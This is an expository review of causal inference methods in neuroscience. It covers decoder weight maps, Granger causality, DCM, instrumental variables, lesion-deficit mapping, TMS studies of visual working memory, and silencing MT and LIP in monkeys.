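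Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 18 men, comparing rest with periods when the men planned to reach for a target. They found evidence that rhythms of 8 to 14 Hz over the sensorimotor cortex, the visual cortex or both responded directly to the instruction to plan. Rhythms in higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, responded only through other cortical activity. "Directly" means without passing through another recorded feature, so an unrecorded process could still lie between the instruction and the rhythm.

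### Why decoder weights mislead

Maps of decoder weights look like maps of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why they are not, with two recording channels:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose two channels record x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. It therefore gives both channels weights of the same size, although x₂ contains no signal. In a causal graph, x₁ is a common effect of s and d, and x₂ is useful because it measures d.

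A decoder can even give the uninformative channel more weight than the informative one. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, one channel correlates with the condition at 0.83 and the other at only 0.04. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the decoder's output correlates with the condition at 0.92.

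Their remedy converts the weights into an *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal the decoder extracts. For a decoder with one output ŝ and weights w, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the recorded channels. Suppose s has a variance of 1, d has a variance of 4 and the two are independent. Then x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 4. With weights of 1 and −1, the entry for x₁ is 5 − 4 = 1 and the entry for x₂ is 4 − 4 = 0. Since Var(ŝ) is 1, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel alone.

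For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the condition, so converting the decoder's weights into a pattern in effect turns a decoding model into an encoding model. Haufe and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, interpretable methods could help a surgeon decide where to cut without damaging a function. An activation pattern can't support that decision, because it doesn't show whether the brain uses the information in a region. For example, activity in the ventral intraparietal area reflects a monkey's heading well, but silencing the area leaves heading judgements intact.

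### Granger causality

Activation patterns show where a signal appears but not how activity in one region influences another. A popular method for studying influence between regions is Granger causality, which comes from economics. It measures whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. For regions X and Y, the quantity is

F = ln(V₁/V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of the errors when a regression predicts Y from its own past, and V₂ is the variance when the regression also uses the past of X. F is zero if X adds nothing. The standard version assumes that the signals' statistical properties stay constant over time. Treating F as evidence of influence further assumes that no unrecorded region drives both X and Y.

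A small example shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose an unrecorded region produces random activity with a variance of 1, which reaches X after one time step and Y after two. X and Y each add independent noise with a variance of 1 and do not affect each other. Y's past doesn't help predict Y, so V₁ is 2. The previous value of X does help, because it contains the activity about to reach Y, so V₂ falls to 1.5. F is therefore 0.29 from X to Y and zero in the other direction, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that X drives Y.

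In fMRI, the blood response creates another problem because its timing can differ between regions. If X drives Y within 50 milliseconds but the blood response starts a second later in X than in Y, the measured signal from Y comes first and the inferred direction can reverse. *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function* (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies showed differing responses create no false positives if they are "minimum-phase", which roughly means that the neural signal could be recovered from present and past measurements alone. A response that rises more slowly can meet this condition, but a pure delay fails it. Researchers have disagreed about whether the real blood response is minimum-phase, and Novelli and colleagues examined the question in three biophysical models. *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*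 (Wen, Rangarajan and Ding, 2013) lists slow sampling and noise as further obstacles.

Tests of Granger causality on fMRI data have given mixed results. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes simulations in which every version of the method was poor at identifying the direction of influence. In one experiment, the links inferred from fMRI matched those found with MEG. In another, the method mostly identified major arteries and veins as causal hubs, perhaps because blood pulses through them at slightly different times.

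### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) tries to separate the neural activity from the blood response. The researcher proposes a set of regions and connections, and the model describes how their hidden neural activity z changes over time. In its basic form, with one experimental input u, the equation is

dz/dt = (A + uB)z + Cu

A contains the connection strengths, B describes how the input changes them, and C describes how the input drives each region. A second set of equations converts each region's neural activity into a blood signal, with parameters that can differ between regions. The software estimates all the parameters from the data and calculates the *model evidence*, the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible in advance. Researchers compare the model evidence across models with different connections.

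DCM therefore handles differing blood responses better than Granger causality applied directly to fMRI signals, provided its blood-flow equations are about right. *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* compared the two methods on spike-and-wave discharges, the abnormal rhythm of absence seizures, and used electrical recordings as an independent check. It presents its results as the first experimental support for estimating connections from hidden neural activity.

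Unrecorded regions remain a problem. If the thalamus drives both V1 and MT but the model includes only the two cortical areas, the model with the most evidence may well overstate the connection between them or include one that doesn't exist. Model evidence ranks only the models the researcher proposed, so a wrong model can rank highest if all the others are worse. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, note that proponents of DCM have themselves called the missing region "a potential deep methodological confound".

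### Finding randomness in the data

Economists often cannot run experiments, so they look for events that assign people to different conditions almost at random. *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research* (Marinescu, Lawlor and Kording, 2018) describes how psychologists and neuroscientists could adapt these *quasi-experimental* designs.

One design uses an *instrumental variable*. To estimate the effect of X on Y, the researcher finds a variable Z that changes X, affects Y only through X and shares no causes with Y. If Z takes two values, 0 and 1, the estimate is

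β = (mean of Y when Z = 1 − mean of Y when Z = 0) / (mean of X when Z = 1 − mean of X when Z = 0)

In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (2023), Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues apply this to a problem with optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons fire in response to light. The light usually activates many neurons at once, so it is hard to tell which of them affected another neuron. They simulated three neurons: a driver and a bystander that both respond to the light, and a target that receives input only from the driver.

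In an invented example, suppose the target fires with a probability of 10 per cent when the driver is silent and 40 per cent when the driver fires. The driver and the bystander each fire on 80 per cent of light pulses and in 5 per cent of intervals without light, and pulses and intervals without light are equally common. The target then fires 33 per cent of the time when the bystander fires and 15 per cent when it does not. A simple comparison would suggest that the bystander raises the target's firing probability by 17 percentage points, although it has no effect.

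The instrument is the *refractory period*, the few milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. A pulse that arrives then has no effect on that neuron but still affects the others. When the bystander is refractory, its firing falls from 80 per cent of pulses to zero, but the target fires just as often, so the estimated effect is zero. When the driver is refractory, its firing also falls from 80 per cent to zero, and the target's falls from 34 to 10 per cent. The estimated effect is therefore (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0) = 0.30, which is the true effect.

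Refractory periods are not completely random, because neurons are refractory more often when the whole network is active. In the simulations, the instrument alone gave a slightly negative effect for the bystander. Lepperød and colleagues corrected this with *difference in differences*, which also subtracts the target's firing at the time of the pulse, in the 2 milliseconds just before the response window. A remaining worry is that the spike that starts a refractory period might itself affect the target.

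The method needs around a million pulses for its estimates to settle, or about 14 hours of stimulation at 20 pulses a second. Lepperød and colleagues expect it to work best in small or sparsely connected systems, or when the light reaches only a few neurons.

*Regression discontinuity* instead compares trials on either side of a threshold. A neuron fires when its input crosses a certain level, so trials with input just below and just above that level should be almost identical except that the neuron fired only in the trials above it. *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* proposes that neurons could use this difference to learn how their own spikes affect reward. A researcher could make the same comparison, but would need to measure the neuron's input closely, and the result would apply only to inputs near the threshold.

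### The case against causal language

Mehler and Kording argue that most connectivity research cannot support causal conclusions. Their criticism covers Granger causality, dynamic causal modelling (DCM) and *functional connectivity*, which usually means the correlation between signals from two regions. These methods use a few recorded signals, and the vastly greater amount of unrecorded brain activity could affect those signals.

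Unrecorded activity can reverse the apparent sign of an influence. Suppose neuron X excites neuron Y, but attention raises the activity of X and lowers that of Y. At any fixed level of attention, Y fires more when X does. A researcher who pools data from attentive and inattentive periods could find a negative correlation and conclude that X inhibits Y.

Mehler and Kording also point out that if each of N neurons can affect every other and itself, there are N² connection strengths to estimate, but recording K signals provides only K² correlations between their present and past values. With 1,000 neurons and two recorded signals, a researcher has four correlations from which to estimate a million connection strengths. Recording more subjects makes the four correlations more precise but doesn't add any. In a simulation study Mehler and Kording cite, leaving 20 per cent of the neurons out of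 the recording reduced the quality of the reconstructed network from 100 to 70 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent.

Mehler and Kording think the field's vocabulary obscures this. "Connectivity", "flow" and "effective" all suggest causes in ordinary English, and they quote one of Kording's own papers, from 2008, as an example of such wording. They would prefer to call most of these measures correlations between regions or neurons.

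Some researchers defend connectivity methods by arguing that correcting for known confounds, such as head movement, improves causal inference even if other confounds remain. Mehler and Kording reply that correction improves prediction, but that any gain in causal knowledge is speculative. Users of DCM can say that they only compare models. This defence is reasonable unless they describe the winning model's parameters as the strengths of real synapses. Other defenders define causality as the transfer of information between signals, not as the effect of an intervention. Granger causality does measure causality in that sense, but it does not predict what would happen if someone silenced a region.

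The critique is strongest against conclusions drawn from a few voxels or electrodes. It does not show how large the error is in any particular study. Mehler and Kording also accept exceptions. If connections are sparse and recordings are fast enough, when one neuron spikes almost immediately after another, the signal can only have travelled through a direct connection between them. Researchers may also be able to record every neuron in very small animals.

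### Adding a few interventions

Some recent methods combine long recordings with a limited number of interventions. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden variables drive the recorded activity and evolve by some rule. In a decision task, these might be the accumulated evidence and the urgency to respond. Recordings alone cannot identify the individual variables, because a model that used their sum and difference could fit the data equally well.

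An intervention breaks this tie if it sets one hidden variable and so cuts that variable's link with its own past. Tolle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, recordings and interventions together determine the hidden variables except for their order, scale and zero point. One condition is that, for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention sets one but not the other.

They tested the method on three simulated models of decision-making. In one, activity decays towards a resting point; in another, it adds up evidence indefinitely; in the third, it settles into one of two stable states. All three can produce recordings that look the same. The method recovered the correct dynamics in each case when the training data included interventions. An earlier version, which assumed linear dynamics, merged the two stable states into one.

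Tolle and colleagues also used the method to predict responses to electrical stimulation in recordings from macaques and people, including an early test at a human brain site left out of the training data. The true hidden variables in these recordings are unknown, so a good prediction does not confirm the proposed mechanism. The proof also requires each intervention to override a variable's usual causes, but a pulse of current in tissue may only add to what the neurons were already doing.

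## Lesions and magnetic stimulation in people

Researchers can rarely intervene directly in a healthy human brain. For most of the field's history they relied on studying damage from strokes, injuries and surgery. Since the 1980s they have also used magnetic pulses to disturb patches of cortex through the skull.

### From a deficit to a function

The best-known surgical case is the patient H.M., who had great difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in forming new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls this kind of evidence causal but only quasi-experimental, because researchers cannot rule out every difference that preceded the damage, such as unnoticed small strokes.

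When a patient fails task A but performs task B normally, neuropsychologists call this a *single dissociation*. The damaged area may serve A and not B, or A may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one shared resource, and A needs 70 per cent of its normal capacity while B needs 30 per cent. Damage that halves this capacity will then abolish A and spare B, even though no part of the brain is dedicated to A.

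A *double dissociation* adds a second patient, with different damage, who performs A normally and fails B. Damage to a single shared resource cannot produce both patients, since anyone with enough capacity for A also has enough for B. The two tasks must therefore depend on at least partly different processes. This inference assumes that the two brains were organised alike before the damage, and that the damage only removed function, without leading either patient to do the task in a new way. Even then, the tasks may share most of their processing and differ in one step.

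The classic double dissociation in vision is between recognising objects and acting on them. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described D.F., a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not recognise objects by their shape, and she did badly when she had to turn a card to match the tilt of a slot. Yet when she posted the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as her hand approached. People with *optic ataxia*, which usually follows damage to the parietal cortex, can recognise objects but misreach for them, and some turn the hand the wrong way when reaching into a slot. Goodale and Milner proposed that a lower (ventral) pathway through the visual cortex serves recognition and an upper (dorsal) one guides action.

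D.F.'s brain evidently carried information about the slot's tilt and used it to guide her hand, but not to report what she saw. Whether the brain uses information can thus depend on the task. D.F. and patients with optic ataxia are not exact opposites, however. Optic ataxia mostly affects reaching for things away from the centre of gaze, while D.F. could look straight at the slot. Her damage also extended beyond the ventral pathway.

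### Why lesion maps put functions in the wrong place

*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that lesion studies now often include hundreds of patients. The standard analysis tests at each voxel whether patients with damage there perform worse than patients without it. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that this method mislocalises functions because damage in one place is correlated with damage in others. When a stroke blocks an artery, it kills tissue along that artery's branches, regardless of the tissue's function.

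Suppose a function fails if either area A or area C is damaged, and area B, which lies between them, plays no part in it. Of 100 stroke patients, 30 have damage to A and B, 30 to B and C, and 40 elsewhere. All 60 patients with damage to B have the deficit and the other 40 don't, so damage to B predicts the deficit perfectly. Damage to A predicts it less well, because 30 of the 70 patients with A intact also have the deficit. A lesion-symptom map will therefore peak at B.

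Even a thousand patients with the same mix of strokes would give the same wrong answer. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* points out that replication in general only entrenches the error, because it is a bias and not noise. The centre of the mapped area can lie far from the critical spot even if the function depends on a single voxel. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, accepts that some patterns of dependence may produce larger errors than others, but insists that the main problem is the distribution of lesions, not of functions.

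Mah and colleagues recommend methods that analyse the whole pattern of damage at once. These methods need suitable patients. In the example, only someone with damage to B alone could show that B doesn't matter. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, a study of language problems after stroke, grouped voxels that tend to be damaged together. The groups closely resembled the territories of blood vessels, and testing these groups displaced the inferred locations less than testing single voxels did.

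Damage can also cut nerve fibres that pass through an area on their way between two others. This is one reason amnesia can follow lesions outside the hippocampus. Some researchers therefore use atlases of brain connections to look for a network common to lesions in different places. Patients often take part months or years after a stroke, so they may score normally because other areas have compensated for the damage.

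### Disturbing the cortex through the skull

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids some of these problems. The researcher sends a brief, strong current through a coil held against the head. The changing magnetic field passes through the skull and induces currents in the cortex below, which make neurons fire out of step with their ongoing activity. Researchers can compare the same person with and without the pulse, time the pulse to within milliseconds, and test performance before the brain has time to reorganise.

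The field induced by a magnetic pulse weakens with distance from the coil but typically covers a centimetre or more of cortex, so a pulse aimed at V1 will often reach V2 as well. The neurons it excites also pass activity on to other areas. Stimulation can impair performance, but weak stimulation sometimes improves it.

Each pulse makes a loud click and taps the scalp, which could distract people regardless of its effect on the brain. Researchers control for this by using a sham coil, which looks and sounds the same but is shielded, or by stimulating the top of the head. They also compare stimuli that the stimulated hemisphere processes with stimuli that it does not. None of these controls is perfect. For example, real pulses over the visual cortex often make people see *phosphenes*, brief flashes of light, but sham pulses do not.

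### Remembering a tilt

Studies of memory for simple pictures show how hard it is, even with TMS, to establish that the brain uses the information we can decode from it. In 2009 Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong showed people two gratings in succession, then a cue that told them which orientation to remember through a blank delay. The gratings on the screen were the same whichever one people had to remember, yet a classifier could tell from fMRI patterns in areas V1 to V4 which one they had been told to remember. This worked even when overall activity was low, according to *Discriminating orientation information with phase consistency in alpha and low-gamma frequency bands*. In the same year John Serences and colleagues decoded orientation from V1 when people had to remember the orientation, and colour when they had to remember the colour. The finding has held up. *Working memory signals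 in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers* still reconstructed the remembered orientation from V1 to V3 five seconds into the delay, with accuracy 12 per cent above chance.

These results inspired the *sensory recruitment* hypothesis, which holds that the areas that first analyse a visual feature are also needed to keep it in mind. But remembered information can be decoded from many places, and the memory need not depend on all of them. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* reports decoding a remembered position from every visual map the researchers examined, and from the superior colliculus in the midbrain.

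Yaoda Xu has argued since 2017 that the memory does not depend on early visual cortex. *Sensory recruitment in visual short-term memory* (Phylactou, Traikapi and colleagues, 2022) sets out her case and the replies to it. She argues that early visual areas have to process whatever comes into view next, which should overwrite anything stored there, yet irrelevant pictures shown during the delay do little harm to memory. She also thinks these areas are poorly wired to sustain activity by themselves. She concludes that the decodable signal is probably feedback from parietal and frontal areas that store the memory.

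Supporters of sensory recruitment reply that V1 has several layers, which could keep incoming signals apart from remembered ones. In 2019 Rosanne Rademaker, Chaipat Chunharas and Serences reported that sensory and remembered information coexist in the human visual cortex. Supporters add that neurons in higher areas are not selective enough to preserve a precise tilt, and that sustained prefrontal activity may direct attention to a memory stored elsewhere. They also say that the brain might hold a memory in temporarily altered synapses, which fMRI would miss.

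A signal fed back from the parietal cortex may still serve as storage that the person later relies on. Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, examined what the signal consists of. They laid two kinds of pattern over gratings of the same orientation, so that the edges would bias decoding in opposite ways while people looked at them. These biases should persist in memory if the brain stores a copy of the percept, but disappear if it stores an abstract record of the tilt. They concluded that the memory is an abstraction. This is evidence against the signal being a simple lingering trace of the original response, but it doesn't show whether people use the signal.

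More recent fMRI work links the signal to performance. In *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* (2026), people remembered an orientation less precisely when the second item was another orientation rather than a sound. The orientation was also harder to decode from activity in visual areas V1–V3 in that case. A shared cause, such as divided attention, could produce both effects.

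### What TMS does to the memory

In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation reveals the content of visual short-term memory* (Silvanto and Cattaneo, 2010), people remembered dots moving left or right while the researchers stimulated the motion area MT. The phosphenes took on some of the remembered motion, but only if they overlapped it in the visual field. The content of the memory had therefore changed the state of MT, or of areas that affect it, enough to alter what people saw.

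Tests of memory performance have given less consistent results. Van de Ven and colleagues stimulated V1 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds after people saw either one or three abstract shapes. Performance fell only at 200 milliseconds and only with three shapes. Rademaker, van de Ven and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of early visual cortex transcranial magnetic stimulation*, had people remember four gratings and stimulated the part of the cortex that maps one of them. Recall errors were *smaller* for the grating at the stimulated location. (The review by Phylactou and colleagues describes this result the other way round.)

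Phylactou and colleagues found 14 papers, eight of which reported enough data to combine. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between TMS and control divided by the standard deviation. Pulses up to 200 milliseconds after the picture disappeared, while people were presumably still encoding it, had an average effect of 0.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 1.25). Later pulses, during maintenance, had an average effect of 0.50 (0.35 to 0.65). The two averages did not differ significantly, and the exact timing of the pulse did not predict the size of the effect. Phylactou and colleagues concluded that early visual cortex helps maintain a memory as well as form it.

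These averages use absolute values, so an improvement counts the same as an impairment. This is partly because some studies compared the two hemispheres without a neutral baseline, which makes it unclear whether one side got worse or the other got better. But absolute values are never negative, so they average above zero even if TMS does nothing. With the standard errors in the maintenance data, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.23. The reported average of 0.50 is well above that, which suggests a real effect, though one smaller than 0.50.

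When Phylactou and colleagues kept the signs of the effects, the encoding effect was −0.60 and the maintenance effect was +0.32, so disturbing the visual cortex during the delay improved memory on average. This still suggests that the stimulation affected the task, but it is an odd result if the pulses were destroying a stored memory. The researchers suggest that weak pulses may strengthen a faint memory trace, or that the mix of methods makes the direction of the effect uninterpretable.

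The individual studies are also small. The three encoding effect sizes above 3 all come from one experiment with 12 people. The same two values from a 2009 study by Cattaneo and colleagues appear in both the encoding and the maintenance data, although the study's two experiments applied stimulation at different times.

### A preregistered test

Phylactou, Shimi and Konstantinou (2023), in *Causal evidence for the role of the sensory visual cortex*, tried to settle the matter with larger samples and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Participants saw a grating for a tenth of a second and, two seconds after it appeared, judged whether a second grating had the same tilt. The researchers delivered a pair of magnetic pulses to one side of the visual cortex, starting 200 or 1,000 milliseconds after the first grating appeared. Participants wore coloured goggles so that only one eye saw the grating.

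They measured performance with d′, which is zero for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of "same" trials on which the person answers "same", F is the proportion of "different" trials on which they do, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The second experiment, with 28 people, compared real and sham pulses:

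| Stimulated hemisphere | Pulse starts | d′, real TMS | d′, sham TMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side as the viewing eye | 200 ms | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Opposite side | 200 ms | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Same side as the viewing eye | 1,000 ms | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Opposite side | 1,000 ms | 1.59 | 1.76 |

The researchers expected stimulation to matter only on the side of the viewing eye, because they assumed that this hemisphere alone would process the grating at first. That assumption is doubtful, because each eye sends signals to both hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from one half of the visual field, so a grating at the centre of gaze reaches both. The sham results add to the doubt, because at 200 milliseconds the two sides differed by 0.71 even with sham pulses, which don't stimulate the brain, compared with 0.94 with real pulses. The researchers attribute the general difference between the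 sides to their repeated stimulation of one hemisphere.

The comparison of real with sham pulses across both sides is more convincing. Real pulses lowered d′ from 1.30 to 1.08 at 200 milliseconds and from 1.31 to 1.11 at 1,000 milliseconds. For someone with no bias towards either answer, each is a drop from about 74 to 71 per cent correct. The data were about eight times as likely if TMS had an effect as if it had none. Dienes (2023) recommended the paper in *The visual cortex can maintain information for up to a second* and published the reviews with it. One reviewer found the evidence strong overall but thought the late effect in the first experiment, where the corresponding ratio was only 3.67, deserved more caution. The same reviewer called sham stimulation a "somewhat controversial" procedure.

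The pulses were strong enough to make many participants see phosphenes, or flashes of light, and the researchers placed the coil so that the flashes would appear where the grating had been. People may therefore have done worse because they saw a flash during the delay. Xu's supporters cannot easily use this explanation, since part of her case is that irrelevant sights barely disturb memory. Early visual cortex probably contributes to remembering a tilt for a second. But a pulse disturbs everything the tissue is doing, so nobody has shown that this contribution depends on the pattern that Harrison and Tong decoded.

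### Training changes which area matters

TMS can also show that an area's role changes with experience. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes experiments on MT and V3A, another visual area that responds to motion. Researchers applied rapid trains of pulses, which alter cortical activity for some time afterwards, and then asked people to judge the direction of moving dots. They found a double dissociation in untrained people without brain lesions. Stimulating V3A impaired judgements when all the dots moved the same way, while stimulating MT impaired them when only 40 per cent did.

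Chen and colleagues (2016) then trained people on displays in which all the dots moved together. After training, stimulating V3A impaired both kinds of judgement, while stimulating MT no longer impaired either. Judging the 40 per cent displays had apparently come to depend on V3A instead of MT, even though people had never practised with those displays.

A researcher who tested only trained people would have concluded that judging motion does not require MT. Experiments on monkeys carry the same risk, because the monkeys usually practise a task for months before anyone silences an area. *Decoding Reveals Plasticity in V3A as a Result of Motion Perceptual Learning* (Shibata, Chang and colleagues, 2012) had already reported that activity in V3A changes with motion training, but decoding could not have revealed that trained people no longer needed MT.

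## Silencing brain areas in animals

In animals, researchers can stop neurons from firing and confirm with an electrode that they have stopped. A magnetic pulse, by contrast, both excites and disrupts the cortex, and researchers can rarely see its effect on the neurons beneath the coil. Silencing can still mislead in two opposite ways. An animal may perform normally without an area its brain usually relies on, because of compensation. Or it may fail because silencing one area disrupts others, even if the silenced area supplies no information for the task (an off-target effect).

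### Ways to silence neurons

In older lesion experiments, researchers removed tissue surgically, which also cut nerve fibres passing through the area. Ibotenic acid, a toxin, appears to kill cell bodies but spare those fibres, according to Brown University course notes titled *Review of Newsome, Wurtz, Dursteler & Mikami, (1985)*.

The alternatives to a lesion are reversible, and researchers call their effect *inactivation*. The drug muscimol silences neurons by activating receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and also spares passing fibres. Cooling slows and then stops communication between neurons. A virus can carry the gene for an engineered inhibitory receptor into neurons, which then fire less when a drug activates the receptor. Light can silence neurons directly if they carry a suitable light-sensitive protein, or indirectly by making nearby inhibitory neurons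 fire.

| Method | Takes effect | Lasts | Tissue affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin lesion | Within a day | Permanently | A few square millimetres of cortex for a small injection |
| Muscimol | Within minutes | Hours | About 2–3 mm in every direction |
| Cooling | Within minutes | Until the tissue warms up | Tissue near the cooling device, sometimes including passing fibres |
| Engineered receptor | Tens of minutes after the drug | Hours | Wherever neurons carry the receptor |
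| Light | Within milliseconds | About as long as the light is on | Often about a millimetre |

Researchers using muscimol have to compare blocks of trials that are hours or a day apart, and in the meantime the animal may tire, improve or learn to manage without the silenced area. Using light instead lets them mix silenced and normal trials at random.

### A selective loss of motion vision

Newsome and Paré's lesion experiments on area MT, reported in *A selective impairment of motion perception following lesions* (1988), are a standard example of success. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes them. Monkeys watched a patch of dots and reported with an eye movement whether the dots were moving up or down. Only some of the dots moved together, while the rest appeared at random. The threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together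 for the monkey to be right 82 per cent of the time.

The researchers injected ibotenic acid into the part of MT that maps the area of the visual field where the dots appeared. The next day, thresholds in that area of the visual field were three to eight times as high. A monkey that had needed 6 per cent of the dots to move together would then need 18 to 48 per cent.

Thresholds in the other half of the visual field, which the intact hemisphere handles, stayed the same, so a loss of interest alone could not explain the result. The monkey could also still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes in the affected half, so it had not gone blind there. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

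With daily practice, the monkey returned to its pre-lesion thresholds within a week. The lesion covered only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex, so the rest of MT may have taken over. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed the whole of MT on one side. Its thresholds fell after the first week but never returned to normal, so pathways outside MT must have supported some of the recovery. MT is therefore necessary for normal motion judgements, though some motion judgements are possible without it.

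Newsome and colleagues also pointed out that a lesion does not show what MT contributes. In principle, MT might send a steady, uninformative drive to another area that holds the signals about direction. They therefore recorded MT neurons during the task to see whether the neurons carried good enough information for it. Decisions based on one neuron would have been 82 per cent correct with 4.4 per cent of the dots moving together, while the monkey needed 6.1 per cent to do as well. This made MT a credible source of the information but did not prove that the monkey used it.

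### Strong decision signals that monkeys can do without

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, seemed an even better candidate for the place where monkeys form such decisions. Many of its neurons fire before the monkey looks at a particular spot, which differs from neuron to neuron. While the monkey watches moving dots, a neuron whose spot contains one of the two answer targets gradually fires more if the motion favours that target and less if it favours the other. The firing rate changes faster when the motion is stronger, as one would expect if the neuron were adding up evidence over time.

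Hanks and colleagues (2006) passed current into LIP and found a small bias towards the target that the stimulated neurons represented. Response times also changed by an amount that fitted the evidence-accumulation account. But current can spread along nerve fibres to other areas, so this experiment alone could not show that the decision depended on LIP.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with MT in the same two monkeys. Firing in LIP predicted the monkeys' choices much better than firing in MT, with average choice probabilities of 0.70 and 0.54. The researchers then injected muscimol into one area or the other and fitted the choices with the curve

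p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here p is the probability of choosing the *contralateral* target, the one on the opposite side from the silenced hemisphere, and x is the strength of motion towards it. The slope β measures sensitivity to motion, and α measures bias.

Silencing MT reduced the slope by 68.5 per cent across six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent across 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant. It also did not produce a reliable bias. For motion that an unbiased monkey would normally judge correctly 82 per cent of the time, these slopes imply accuracies of 62 per cent with MT silenced and 81 per cent with LIP silenced. The reported change and test statistic for LIP suggest a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly a 9 per cent loss of sensitivity to a 2 per cent gain. The silenced part of LIP could therefore make a small contribution, but not one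 as large as MT's.

The muscimol did affect behaviour in a separate task, in which two targets flashed briefly and the monkeys could look at the remembered location of either. With LIP silenced, they chose the contralateral target about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements towards it landed 0.36 degrees further off. This makes it unlikely that the drug had failed to work.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether the brain was compensating for the silenced LIP. Performance did not change systematically within or across sessions. In 13 sessions they tested the monkeys during the muscimol infusion, and again found no systematic effect. To test whether the other hemisphere was taking over, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, and found no clear deficit in six sessions. They concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear to be critical for these judgements,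 though LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can perform the same function.

One such area is area 8Ar in the prefrontal cortex. *Dual Coding Theory Explains Biphasic Collective Computation in Neural Decision-Making* (2017) notes that it also carries information about the eye movement a monkey is planning when it judges direction. The paper cites a study of related brain regions in rats as further evidence of redundancy.

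### A bias that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. They first mapped the neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look. These neurons spanned 6 to 10 mm from front to back. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex by volume as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked the monkeys' choices from the first trials onwards.

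Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two others judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol, and the fourth received clozapine, which activated an engineered receptor in LIP.

In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four monkeys chose the contralateral target less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on only about 60 per cent of trials when that target was correct, but on 80 to 100 per cent when the other was. The effect on sensitivity was inconsistent. A bias alone can produce this kind of unequal accuracy. If a monkey is normally right 82 per cent of the time for either target, subtracting 1 from the exponent β(x − α) on every trial lowers its accuracy to 62 per cent for one target and raises it to 92 per cent for the other. Overall accuracy falls only to 77 per cent, and the slope does not change.

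The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons stayed silent. It also grew weaker from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the monkey with the engineered receptor, the dose of clozapine varied between sessions and strongly affected the bias, which could have hidden a similar decline.

At the end of some sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth. Both strongly preferred the piece on the same side as the silenced hemisphere. Silencing LIP was therefore still affecting their behaviour, even though they had largely overcome its effect in the decision task.

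Some details weaken the evidence for fading. The within-session analysis included only sessions that began with a statistically significant bias. Some of those biases will have been large partly by chance, so they would tend to shrink anyway. One monkey received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session and usually 20 afterwards, which could explain part of the fading across its sessions. But the fading was gradual, appeared with both tasks and was highly reliable within sessions in three of the four monkeys.

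### What the LIP experiments establish

Jeurissen and colleagues say their findings readily explain why Katz and colleagues saw no bias. But compensation alone cannot explain it, because Katz and colleagues looked for changes over time, and a bias as large and lasting as the one Jeurissen and colleagues found should have appeared in Katz's early trials.

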